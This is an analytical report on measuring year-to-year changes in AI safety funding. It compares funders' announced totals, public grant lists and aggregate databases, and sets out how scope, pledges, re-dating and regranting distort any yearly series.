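# Measuring year-to-year volatility of AI safety funding

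## What counts as AI safety funding, and what counts as volatility

AI safety funding is money for work meant to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as the risk that a system escapes its operators' control or helps someone build a biological weapon. The money comes from a few foundations, many private donors, several governments and the AI companies themselves. No official body publishes a yearly total, so anyone measuring year-to-year changes has to build the series from grant lists, announcements and estimates. They must first decide which work belongs to the field and whether to count money when it is promised, paid out or spent.

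### The field and its boundary

A narrow count of AI safety funding includes only technical research, the core of the field. Researchers try to make AI models pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment), prevent harm from models that don't (control), work out what happens inside models (interpretability) and test what models can do (evaluation). A broad count also includes policy work on laws and international agreements, security work such as protecting models against theft, and the training of new researchers, which funders call fieldbuilding or capacity building.

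The 2025 total for Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder, depends on which work is counted and how complete the records are. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest kept by a small grantmaking platform, adds up the public grant lists and shows $324.3 million from Coefficient's fund for AI work. Adding its fund for opportunities in global catastrophic risk brings the total to $409.3 million, 26 percent more. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. That amount exceeds the AI fund's whole list even though the description leaves out policy, presumably because the public lists omit some grants.

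The spread matters more for yearly changes than for any single year. Coefficient gives $168 million as its 2024 figure for the same three kinds of work, so on a constant scope its commitments rose by 109 percent in 2025. Comparing that $168 million with $409.3 million would give a rise of 144 percent, and comparing it with $324.3 million would give 93 percent, although the funder's actions were the same in every case.

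Election spending is harder to classify. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) described safety money entering election campaigns. A broad definition of "policy" would include this money, but the series would then peak in election years and dip between them. It probably belongs on a separate line.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, so older and newer records list the same funder under different names. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A growing part comes from other donors: Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing over $100 million from them in 2024, across all its causes, and more than twice that in 2025. In an appeal for more AI safety funders, the organisation described its own giving and that of Good Ventures as "a concentrated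 share" of the field's philanthropic money.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which dates from 2019, has no endowment. Part-time evaluators recommend grants, and wealthy individuals pay for them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was the only one paying until Moskovitz joined him in 2026. The field's two best-known funders now draw partly on the same fortune.

Smaller funds also support AI safety. Some, such as Longview Philanthropy, advise rich donors, and others pool gifts and pass them on. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the oldest, closed in August 2026, and its parent organisation replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which leaves a break in the record. Many of these funds also regrant, meaning they pass on money from another funder. In 2025, Coefficient gave the training organisation BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants itself,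 so adding up both organisations' grants would count some dollars twice.

Private donors who give outside any fund are the hardest to track. When Lightcone Commons, a new joint grant round, launched in July 2026, its announcement listed two anonymous donors offering at least $3 million and $2 million. By November the website no longer mentioned the donors.

Governments fund AI safety through research programs and institutes. In the United States, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which funds university work on interpretability and control. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pool of over £27 million to which Anthropic, OpenAI and several foundations also contribute. Nobody has published how much each contributed, so the pool can't be divided accurately by type of funder.

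AI companies pay for safety mainly by employing their own researchers, and that spending leaves little public record. They also support outside researchers, often in kind. The AI company Thinking Machines offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). According to Manifund, the chip maker NVIDIA promised UK researchers computing time that it valued at $250 million over five years. Both companies set the prices used to value their own contributions. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is somewhere between a company and a foundation.

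### One dollar, from pledge to spending

Private money usually begins as a pledge, a non-binding public statement of intent. Before its stock market debut, Anthropic said it would put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund. Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) put the stake at around $100 billion if the company reached a valuation of $2 trillion. At half that valuation, the same pledge would be worth $50 billion, even if nobody's plans had changed. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity. How much of either sum will go to AI safety is unknown. The 2026 forum post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* is vaguer still, saying that dozens of philanthropists are "hoping to deploy" tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance.

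Pledges can lapse without any announcement. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once said it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund found no sign that it had given the money, and the statement is no longer on the foundation's website.

Money becomes a commitment when a funder approves a grant. Funders usually record the full amount in the year of approval, even if they pay it over several years. Coefficient Giving described a $68 million renewal over three years for Epoch AI, which gathers data on AI progress. Counting commitments would put all $68 million in one year and nothing in the next two, while counting payments would put about $23 million in each year if the payments were equal. Some approvals also don't fully commit the funder to pay. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommendation it had published days earlier. A first instalment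 had already gone out, but SFF's funders declined to pay the rest.

Next comes payment, when the money reaches the recipient, and then spending, when the recipient uses it for salaries, computing or rent. Spending most closely reflects the amount of work done, but recipients seldom announce it. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, for instance, reports what several funders committed during 2025, not what the nonprofit laboratory spent that year.

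The amounts at each stage can differ widely, even for one funder on one day. In late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had a goal of $1 billion in a year across all its programs. Manifund, drawing on reporting by the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, noted that the foundation had announced $815 million, approved grant agreements for over $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million. A yearly table that used the goal would show about five times as much funding as one that used the payments.

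### The federal sequence

US government money passes through legally defined stages. Congress first grants budget authority, which is permission to commit money in a fiscal year. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, then releases that authority to agencies in portions. An agency incurs an obligation when it signs a contract or grant that binds it to pay, and the payment itself is an outlay. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) explains the three terms as funds provided, committed and used. "Used" means that the government has paid, though a university that receives the grant may not have spent the money yet.

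| Private money | Closest federal stage | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | The President's budget request, or a law authorizing a later appropriation | Loose; neither gives an agency money to commit |
| A funder's own budget for the year (before any grant) | Budget authority | Loose; a foundation can revise its budget, while an agency may not exceed what Congress has provided |
| Commitment | Obligation | Close |
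| Payment | Outlay | Close |
| Spending | No separate stage | For an agency's own staff, outlay and spending nearly coincide |

The easiest figures to find are private commitments and federal budget authority, which belong to different rows. The mismatch affects measured volatility because federal money can take years to move from one stage to the next. The White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026) warns that a change in obligations need not come from an equal change in budget authority, or produce an equal change in outlays, in the same year. The lag is modest for the government as a whole. Under the 2027 budget proposal, 78 percent of new authority would become outlays in the same year. But pensions and health benefits dominate that average, and research grants move more slowly. At the end of fiscal year 2024, the National Science Foundation had $18.4 billion obligated but not yet paid and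 less than $0.8 billion still to obligate, according to OMB's *Balances of Budget Authority*. A sharp cut in its authority would therefore reach outlays gradually, making them look steadier than the decisions behind them.

Federal and private grants also follow different calendars. The federal fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends, so a federal grant signed in November 2025 counts toward 2026, while a private grant signed the same day counts toward 2025.

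### Growth, volatility and uncertainty

Volatility here means how much funding varies from year to year around its trend. People often also use the word for fast growth or for uncertainty about the true figure. Three invented series, in millions of dollars, illustrate the differences.

| Series | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 100 | 120 | 144 | 173 |
| Volatility | 100 | 170 | 95 | 173 |
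| Uncertainty | 90 to 150 | 90 to 150 | 90 to 150 | 90 to 150 |

In the growth series, funding rises by 20 percent every year. The total changes a great deal, but the volatility is zero because every year falls on the trend. The volatility series has the same first and last values, and so the same average growth, but it rises 70 percent, falls 44 percent and then rises 82 percent.

For the uncertainty series, suppose that funders gave exactly $120 million every year, but the surviving records only place each year's total between $90 million and $150 million. An analyst who used $90 million for one year and $150 million for the next would report a 67 percent increase, even though funding had not changed. A range that wide could also hide a real fall.

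Real funding records mix growth, volatility and uncertainty. The doubling of Coefficient's commitments in 2025 is mostly growth, and whether it also counts as volatility depends on the years around it. Revisions are a form of uncertainty. In the second half of September 2026, the 2025 total on the public list of Coefficient's catastrophic-risk opportunities fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified grants. Manifund recorded the change nine months after 2025 had ended. The revision does not mean that any recipient lost money, but anyone who compared one year's figure from before it with the next year's figure from after it would have measured a false change in funding.

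### The claim behind the measurement

People measure the volatility of AI safety funding because of a common claim that the field depends on less steady money than government programs against other catastrophes do. The claim seldom comes with a calculation. For example, TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) called independent scrutiny of leading AI systems "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". It started from a projection by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who put the charitable assets tied to OpenAI and Anthropic at roughly $370 billion. A payout of 10 percent a year would give $37 billion annually for all causes, and she thought this could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and payout rates rose. TNW argued that an estimate that could rise that much must also be able to fall.

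That is a sound point about a forecast, but it is little evidence of how much funding has moved so far. The same article notes that Coefficient's money has come overwhelmingly from a Facebook fortune. The exposure may be wider than that. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied to AI, and asks, without answering, what would happen if the leading companies lost 80 percent of their value.

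The one precedent for a sudden loss of funding is the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022, which also ended a charitable fund that had begun giving to AI safety earlier that year. Afterwards, according to the forum post *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do most good), funding became "even more dramatically concentrated" in Open Philanthropy. Concentration alone doesn't show whether funding is volatile, because a single large funder can keep a field's budget steady for years or double it in one.

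The claim about government funding also needs checking. Congress has enacted all its regular spending bills on time for only three fiscal years since 1977, and the stopgap laws it passes instead typically continue the previous year's amounts, which keeps the figures steady. But Congress also passed four emergency funding laws for the pandemic in 2020, and in 2025 it cancelled $9.4 billion it had already approved. Private donors also fund work on other catastrophic risks. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* gives a rough guess of about $30 million in total for nuclear security. Comparing AI philanthropy with a federal biodefense program therefore means comparing two kinds of funder as well as two risks, and either could explain a difference in volatility.

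## Grant databases and funders' own totals

A yearly series for private AI safety funding can be built from grant databases, which list the recipient, amount and date of each grant, or from the annual totals that funders announce, usually in a blog post or an annual letter. The databases are rarely complete, though outsiders can sort the grants however they like. Funders' totals should be complete, but nobody outside the organisation can check them or change what they include. For 2024, the field's two best-known funders each announced a total more than twice what outside analysts counted in public lists. Before using such figures to compute volatility, an analyst needs to know how much of the gap comes from differences in scope and how much from grants missing from the lists.

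### How grants get onto a list

Coefficient Giving keeps a separate database for each of its funds. According to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, these hold "the vast majority" of grants, and an entry typically appears within a few months. Staff withhold a few grants because publicity could put the recipient at risk, delay others until the recipient has made its own announcement, and sometimes combine several similar grants into one entry. Coefficient's guidance for recipients, *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions*, indicates that a grant normally becomes public only after Coefficient has paid it. The databases therefore record commitments, but when each one appears depends on paperwork. Open Philanthropy's earlier *Our process for publishing grant pages* also mentioned a backlog.

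The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes recommendations. Evaluators estimate how useful each extra dollar would be to an applicant, the funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator, and software uses both to calculate recommended amounts. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $19.01 million in recommended grants. Of that, $3.99 million had already gone out as speculation grants, which individual advisers approve quickly outside the main timetable, and $15.02 million remained to be paid. Another $0.85 million had gone out in speculation grants that exceeded the eventual recommendation, which brought the total to $19.86 million. SFF warned that some listed grants might never happen and that others might be added later.

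EA Funds, which hosts the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), launched a database to show payouts on public grants, including the LTFF's. At a fund this small, the amounts approved and paid can differ noticeably. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported that the LTFF recommended $6.29 million in grants in the 11 months to March 2024 and paid $5.36 million, 15 percent less.

### Scope and missing grants at Coefficient Giving

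The table sets Coefficient's announced totals beside what its public lists contain, in millions of dollars.

| Record | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced: technical safety only | 46 | 157 | – |
| Announced: technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 expected |
| Outside count from the public database | 63.6 | – | – |
| Public list of the AI fund | – | 324.3 | 240.6 so far |
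| AI fund plus catastrophic-risk opportunities fund | – | 409.3 | 286.9 so far |

The figures for technical safety alone come from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). If both announcements count grants in the same way, subtracting these figures from the broader totals leaves $122 million for security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $194 million in 2025. Funding for technical safety more than tripled while the rest grew by 59 percent, so a series restricted to technical research shows a much larger jump than a broad one.

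The split also helps explain the low outside counts for 2024. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026), a page on a reference site that uses an AI model to check claims against sources, cites an analysis that found $28 million of technical safety grants in Open Philanthropy's 2024 records. That is $140 million less than the announced $168 million. Of that difference, $122 million, or 87 percent, is for security and fieldbuilding, which the analysis left out. The other $18 million is the gap between the analysis's count and the funder's own figure for technical safety. Some of that gap is probably due to timing, since the analysis's wording, that Open Philanthropy "has made" these grants in 2024, suggests the count was taken before the year ended.

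The $63.6 million count, from January 2025, is harder to break down. It covers AI safety more broadly and exceeds the funder's $46 million figure for technical safety, so at least $17.6 million of it must be for other work, presumably fieldbuilding or governance, unless the database and the funder dated or classified some grants differently. The count is still $104 million below the announced total. If the database held 61 percent of the money for this count, as it did for technical grants, missing grants would account for about $41 million of the gap, and differences in scope would account for the remaining 60 percent or so. If the database was already complete, differences in scope would explain the whole gap. The answer probably lies between these two cases, though policy grants complicate the comparison. The announced total excludes them, so any policy grants in the $63.6 million make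 the gap look smaller by the same amount.

For 2025 the gap is reversed, and the two public lists add up to $58.3 million more than the announced total. The lists include policy grants, and possibly work on other risks, that the announced total excludes, but they also lack some grants that it includes. If the lists and the announcement date grants the same way, the extra grants must be worth exactly $58.3 million more than the missing ones. For example, if $100 million of the listed grants fell outside the announced scope, about $42 million of grants within that scope would be missing from the lists. Determining the actual amounts would require classifying each grant.

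The number of entries suggests that the lists omit many grants or group many together. Coefficient counts more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025 in its letter. The AI fund's list for that year has 189 entries for all its work, and the second fund's has 43. If every technical grant had its own entry, at most 32 entries would be left for policy, security and fieldbuilding, which is implausibly few.

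In 2026 the lists became nearly useless as a guide to the current year. The March letter had said that AI giving might not increase dramatically, but by September Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion and had committed $352 million in August alone. On 1 November, Manifund reported that the two public lists held $286.9 million for the year so far, less than Coefficient Giving had committed in August. Manifund identified three of the missing grants: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving; more than $70 million for the laboratory Redwood Research; and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Adding them brings the lists to about $527 million, around half of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit.

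Comparing the lists alone would show a 30 percent fall from 2025, or 16 percent after scaling ten months of grants up to twelve, but Coefficient expects its commitments to nearly triple. The error is larger than in earlier years partly because the grants are bigger. Coefficient made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026, so a few late entries can now change whether the series shows a rise or a fall.

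Mixing the two kinds of record is equally misleading. Comparing the outside count for 2024 with the announced total for 2025 would give an increase of 452 percent instead of 109 percent.

### Several totals for one SFF year

An outside count of SFF's 2024 giving came to $19.86 million, while the chart on SFF's homepage shows $41 million. Both figures cover all causes, but the outside count included only the main round.

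SFF ran a second round that year for safeguards built into AI chips, and SFF's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) breaks the round's $4.1 million down by donor. SFF also had a committee that chose recipients itself, without taking applications. SFF's *Initiative Committee* lists 28 of its grants for 2024, which total $16.6 million. The largest was $4 million to the Canadian research institute Mila. The three parts add up to $40.6 million, which rounds to the chart's figure, so the missing half was listed on other pages of the same website.

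Totals for the other years can be added up the same way. The table uses the round totals from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the committee's list and the later round announcements.

| Year | Total, $ million | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.0 | One round |
| 2020 | 5.4 | Two rounds |
| 2021 | 19.4 | Two rounds |
| 2022 | 18.1 | Two rounds |
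| 2023 | 32.7 | Two rounds, without Lightspeed Grants |
| 2024 | 40.6 | Main round, chip round and committee grants |
| 2025 | 34.9 | One round |
| 2026 | 63.6 | Main Round only |

The column adds up to $216.7 million, and SFF gives its lifetime total as about $216 million, so the chart is unlikely to contain any large block of grants beyond these.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) total for 2023 depends on whether it includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate grant programme. SFF included this money in its announcement for the second half of that year at Tallinn's request, but the chart evidently leaves it out. SFF's giving fell by 4 percent from 2023 to 2024 if Lightspeed is counted, but rose by 24 percent if it is not. Some of the Lightspeed recommendations also overlapped with speculation grants that had already gone out. SFF counted the overlap under Lightspeed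 when it added up recommendations, but under speculation grants when it added up money distributed.

The figures disagree even more for the following year. The main round grew from $19.86 million in 2024 to $34.92 million in 2025, a rise of 76 percent, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). The chart shows a fall of 15 percent, from $41 million to $35 million. The difference comes from the committee's grants. The committee's list contains only 2024 grants, with a note that later ones may not be there yet, and the chart's 2025 figure leaves almost no room for any. Whether the total rose or fell depends on whether the committee stopped giving or SFF hasn't published its later grants.

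None of these totals covers only AI safety. Outside analysts who sorted the 2024 main round by cause put the AI portion at $13.2 million or $15.0 million, and a similar analysis for 2025 gave about $29.4 million. AI funding in the main round thus roughly doubled, growing faster than the round as a whole. As of 1 November, SFF had not reported results for three small 2026 rounds for climate, animal welfare and human enhancement, which it expected to total $6–12 million. These rounds will probably raise SFF's 2026 total without adding much to AI safety funding.

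### Records that change after the year has ended

Late publication always makes the latest year in a series too low. While Open Philanthropy staff were still publishing the 2021 grants, most of the missing ones were from the end of the year. Smaller funders can be slower. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, put its 2025 grants online in July 2026.

This bias misled a compiler of effective altruism grants across all causes, who concluded in 2025 that giving had been falling steadily since 2022. A reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of its catastrophic-risk spending for that year. The compiler added the unpublished grants, along with several funders omitted from the first version, and withdrew the conclusion. But the additions covered only recent years, so the corrected chart included sources for those years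 that it lacked for earlier ones, and could show a rise that never happened.

Scaling up a partial year doesn't reliably solve the problem either. The compiler doubled some funders' figures for the first half of 2025, which works only if they give at an even pace. But giving can be uneven, and Coefficient committed more in August 2026 than in all of 2025.

Re-dating is a different defect because it can move money out of a year that looked finished. The 2025 total for Coefficient's catastrophic-risk opportunities fund fell by $12 million, which lowered the combined total of the two funds by only 3 percent, but the effect of re-dating on a yearly change can be larger. If staff move a grant from one year to the next, the first year loses the money and the second gains it, so the difference between the two years changes by twice the grant's amount.

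Funders also revise the amounts they have recorded. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)* reproduces an Open Philanthropy grant of $680,000 with a note that the amount changed in September 2025, fourteen months after the award. A comment on *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants* describes a larger correction at the Global Health and Development Fund, which, like the LTFF, is part of EA Funds. Its recorded total for 2022 rose from $4.8 million to $11 million about a year late, and its total for 2023 rose from nothing to $3.4 million. These corrections changed the recorded drop in giving between the two years from 100 percent to 69 percent.

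Classification can leave money out of AI safety totals entirely. In October 2026, Coefficient announced that when it and Good Ventures invest in for-profit AI or biosecurity companies, they will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that no financial interest influences their policy funding. Coefficient expects to make hundreds of millions of dollars of these investments by the end of 2027, according to the foundation's website, cited by Manifund. The cash pays for work on AI or biosecurity, but anyone who sorts grants by recipient could easily file it under global health.

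Comparing years after the same delay fixes most of these defects. For example, one can compare the list's 2025 entries as of November 2026 with its 2024 entries as of November 2025. This requires dated copies of the list, because in the current version, older years have had more time to gain entries.

### The decline and closure of the LTFF

The LTFF's records show a real fall in funding, and also how hard it is to measure funding in the year a fund closes. The LTFF gave around $5–6 million a year through 2024, then $1.16 million in 2025. Its public database is incomplete, with 700 grants worth $30.6 million since 2017, while a payout chart from EA Funds counts 823 grants worth $35.5 million. For 2025, however, the two agree to the dollar on 20 grants. Both rely on the same organisation's bookkeeping, so a grant that nobody has entered would be missing from both, but selective publication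 can't explain a drop of about four-fifths.

A shortage of money doesn't seem to explain the drop either. When the fund closed in August 2026, it still had about $3.7 million, more than three times what it had given in the previous year. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the departing head described other grantmakers entering the field, better uses for the managers' time, and the legal difficulties of making grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. A yearly series records the drop as lost funding, although the recipients may have found money elsewhere.

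The total for 2026 depends heavily on what counts as a grant. The public database showed $0.69 million on 1 November, up from $0.3 million two weeks earlier, after staff added seven back-dated grants. The payout chart showed $1.52 million. The managers also set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and longtermist projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. They set aside about $0.9 million more to start the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Counting all of this would bring the year's total to as much as $5 million, close to the fund's normal level.

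Combining the LTFF and its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, into one series would create further problems. EA Funds gave the new fund a narrower remit. The LTFF could support any work on the long-term future, while the Transformative AI Fund accepts biosecurity and nuclear projects only where they involve AI. The new fund will also leave some private grants out of its database and include them only in summary reports. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* does not carry over an earlier assessment of the old fund to the new one, and keeping the two separate is also safer in a funding series. As of 1 November, none of the new fund's grants were public, so a combined series would currently end in a gap that looks like a collapse in funding.

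### Databases built from other lists

Several projects combine these lists. The oldest large one is Vipul Naik's Donations List Website, which Longterm Wiki describes as an open-source database of $72.8 billion in donations by more than 75 donors between 1969 and 2023. AI safety is a tiny part of it. Naik asks users to treat his data as preliminary and not fully vetted. The database can help with the early years, when there were few funders, but it stops before the recent growth in AI safety funding.

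Manifund built Trace to be more comprehensive. *Announcing Trace* reported in August 2026 that the database covered $2.8 billion across more than 4,500 grants and 700 funders, going back to 2003. Software regularly copies data from most of its sources, which include funders' websites, US tax filings, announcements by recipients and Naik's database. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause tags and that some may be wrong. A wrong tag on a $160 million grant would substantially change the total for that year.

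For funders that don't report their giving, Trace contains Manifund's best guesses, marked as estimates. One such funder is the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money for urgent projects. Trace lists $15.0 million for the fund in 2025 and $25.0 million in 2026, an increase of 67 percent, but itemised grants make up only 9 percent of the money recorded for it over its lifetime. A volatility calculation that included this increase would largely measure the difference between two round guesses.

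Trace also grows. By 1 November 2026 its total had reached $3.5 billion, up 25 percent from the launch figure, while the number of grants had risen by about 9 percent. The year of its earliest dated grant had changed from 2003 to 2007. Additions of that size can come from new giving, newly found old grants or new estimates, so comparing one download with a later one mixes changes in funding with improvements in the database.

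The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, also from Manifund, covers far fewer funders but explains in footnotes where each number comes from and how figures have changed since earlier editions. Most of the evidence of re-dating above comes from those notes. Its summary table is a poor basis for calculating a yearly change because the 2025 column mostly contains past giving, while the 2026 column combines plans, extrapolations and, for Longview Philanthropy, a $200 million target from recruitment material that Longview has since taken down.

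Trace, Longterm Wiki and the *EA Grants Database*, another site that lists grants from funders in the effective altruism movement, all draw on what funders publish. If Coefficient leaves out a grant, all three may lack it, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Regranting and the same money twice

Combining funders' lists can also count regranted money twice. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF $3.1 million, and the LTFF made $6.67 million in grants, so adding the two lists would count up to $3.1 million twice. SFF's 2024 main round included $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, $522,000 for Longview and $90,000 for Manifund, which together made up 6 percent of the money recommended. All three pass money on, although some of these grants may have paid for their own staff. Joint rounds can also cause double counting. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) put $1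 million into SFF's 2024 round for chip safeguards, and FLI's *2024 Grants* mentions that it took part, so a compiler who adds FLI's full giving to SFF's would count that money twice.

The largest possible double count among the published lists comes from Moskovitz joining the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) as a funder in 2026. He is funding $29.03 million of the $63.13 million recommended in the Main Round, and Tallinn is funding the other $34.10 million. SFF's grant list names Moskovitz himself as the source and doesn't mention Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures, which suggests that Coefficient's total excludes the money and can be added to SFF's. If Coefficient's total does include it, the sum counts the $29.03 million twice, an error of less than 3 percent of Coefficient's total of over $1 billion.

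SFF's yearly total rose by 82 percent in 2026, and nearly the whole increase came from $29.03 million from a second donor, Moskovitz, who was already the main source of money for Coefficient. Tallinn's recommended giving was almost flat, at $34.33 million in 2025 and $34.10 million in 2026. Counting Moskovitz's share with the rest of his giving gives a better measure of how steadily each donor supports the field, while leaving it in SFF's total is more useful for estimating how much applicants to SFF can expect.

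There are two consistent ways to avoid double counting. A compiler can count money where it starts and ignore later regrants, or count it where it ends up and ignore grants to regranters. Over many years the two methods should come to similar totals, apart from the regranters' own costs, but they can put the same money in different years. Coefficient approved its $25.6 million grant to BlueDot Impact in 2025, when BlueDot's published rapid grants came to $9,516. In 2026, BlueDot gave out about $9.1 million by 1 November. Counting at the start puts the whole grant in 2025, while counting at the end shows almost nothing until the following year. (Multi-year grants raise a similar question even without a regranter.)

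The second method is harder to apply when funders transfer whole programmes. In September 2026, Coefficient handed its career-development funding to BlueDot, with a grant to support it. Small awards that used to appear under Coefficient will now appear under BlueDot or not at all. On 1 November, BlueDot reported a total of 1,181 rapid grants worth about $3.5 million, but its browsable list held 851 entries worth $2.1 million.

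### Choosing records for a yearly series

Counting at the original source is usually better, because a few large funders publish enough data to support it. Coefficient's announced totals measure yearly change more reliably than its public lists, which are best for seeing who received the money. For SFF, a compiler can build the yearly series from round totals as long as every year includes the same kinds of grant.

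| Source | Years | Unit recorded | Known omissions | Fitness for a yearly series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, public lists | 2015 onward for AI | Commitments, usually visible after payment | Withheld grants; many recent large ones | Usable for older years; misleading for the current year |
| Coefficient Giving, announced totals | 2024 to 2026 | Commitments | Policy grants; any itemised breakdown | Best for recent changes, but 2026 is still a projection |
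| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2019 to 2026 | Recommendations plus excess speculation grants | Lightspeed in the 2023 chart; possibly committee grants after 2024 | Good after adding the same components each year; includes other causes |
| EA Funds, LTFF database | 2017 to 2026 | Payouts | About 123 grants worth $4.9 million | Good through 2025; closing year unclear |
| Donations List Website | 1969 to 2023 | Donations, as each source reports them | Everything after 2023; data not fully vetted | Cross-check for early years |
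| Manifund, Trace | 2007 onward | Mixed, including estimates | Grants that funders don't publish; Lightcone Commons still planned in August 2026 | Only after removing estimates and duplicates and freezing one download |
| Manifund, funder bulletin | 2025, with expectations for 2026 | Mixed | Smaller funders in its summary table; unpublished grants | Unsuitable as a series; useful for tracking revisions |

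## Estimates of the whole field's spending

Published estimates of AI safety funding range from $1.75 million for 2014 to $2.879 billion for all years together. Much of that range is real growth, and the rest comes from differences in method. Some estimates add up the budgets of the organisations doing the work, while others add up funders' grants. They also differ on whether to include government funding and money not yet given. Combining them into one long yearly series therefore creates jumps that never happened.

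### Organisations' budgets, 2014 to 2017

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, a 2017 guest post on the website AI Impacts, estimated the field's spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. These figures amount to rises of 87 percent in 2015, 100 percent in 2016 and a forecast 60 percent in 2017.

The study covered organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people. Some organisations described their work this way, and people in the field pointed out others. Where only part of an organisation's work qualified, the study estimated the share from its list of projects. It left out near-term AI policy and computer scientists working on related problems for other reasons. Where possible, it counted money when the work took place,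 so its figures are closer to spending than to commitments.

The 2014 figure is the most reliable, because the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did almost all the work that year. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had programs, and the total depended on guesses about how fast universities spent their grants and how much company researchers cost. The guess about company researchers affects the trend as well as the level. In the study's model, a researcher who moved from a lightly funded nonprofit to OpenAI cost roughly ten times as much while perhaps doing the same work. Several researchers made such moves, so part of the doubling in 2016 may be higher pay.

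AI Impacts called the 2017 forecast "a very loose guess". The forecast omitted a new centre under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the next round of grants from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). It was also made without accounts for a rationality training organisation that might make up more than a tenth of the total. Ending this series in 2016 is safer.

### Funders' grants, 2019 and 2024

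The next widely used figure is $40 million for 2019, from *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. 80,000 Hours estimated how the effective altruism movement divided its money among causes, with AI receiving 10 percent of a $416 million total.

The estimate relies mostly on Open Philanthropy's grants database. The article averaged the funder's grants over 2017 to 2019, made small adjustments, and added a share of the $30 million a year that it guessed all other donors gave to long-term causes and movement building. It split that $30 million among causes based on a general impression, and it described every figure as extremely rough. The estimate excludes donors outside the movement.

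The $40 million that 80,000 Hours published is an average that hides large swings between years. A spreadsheet behind a later tally of AI safety grants lists $43.2 million in 2017, $4.3 million in 2018 and $63.8 million in 2019, apparently almost all from Open Philanthropy. The mean is $37.1 million, close to the published figure. Two Open Philanthropy grants explain the swings: $30 million to OpenAI in March 2017, and $55 million over five years, granted in 2019, to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University. Together they account for 76 percent of the three years' money. So $40 million is a fair description of a typical year in the late 2010s, but it is a poor estimate for 2019 and can't be used to measure volatility.

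The later tally, which its compiler posted on two forums and last updated in January 2025, put funding in 2024 at $111.2 million.

| Funder or program | 2024, $ million |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 63.6 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 13.2 |
| US National Science Foundation | 10.0 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | 9.9 |
| Future of Life Institute | 5.0 |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | 4.0 |
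| AI Safety Fund, which several AI companies set up | 3.0 |
| Manifund | 1.5 |
| Others | 1.0 |

The tally is meant to cover research on risks from advanced AI, and it excludes AI companies' own safety teams. Its chart of earlier years also leaves out a cryptocurrency gift of about $665 million that FLI received in 2021. That omission is sensible because FLI kept most of the money. The 2024 figure for FLI is an estimate based on announced programs.

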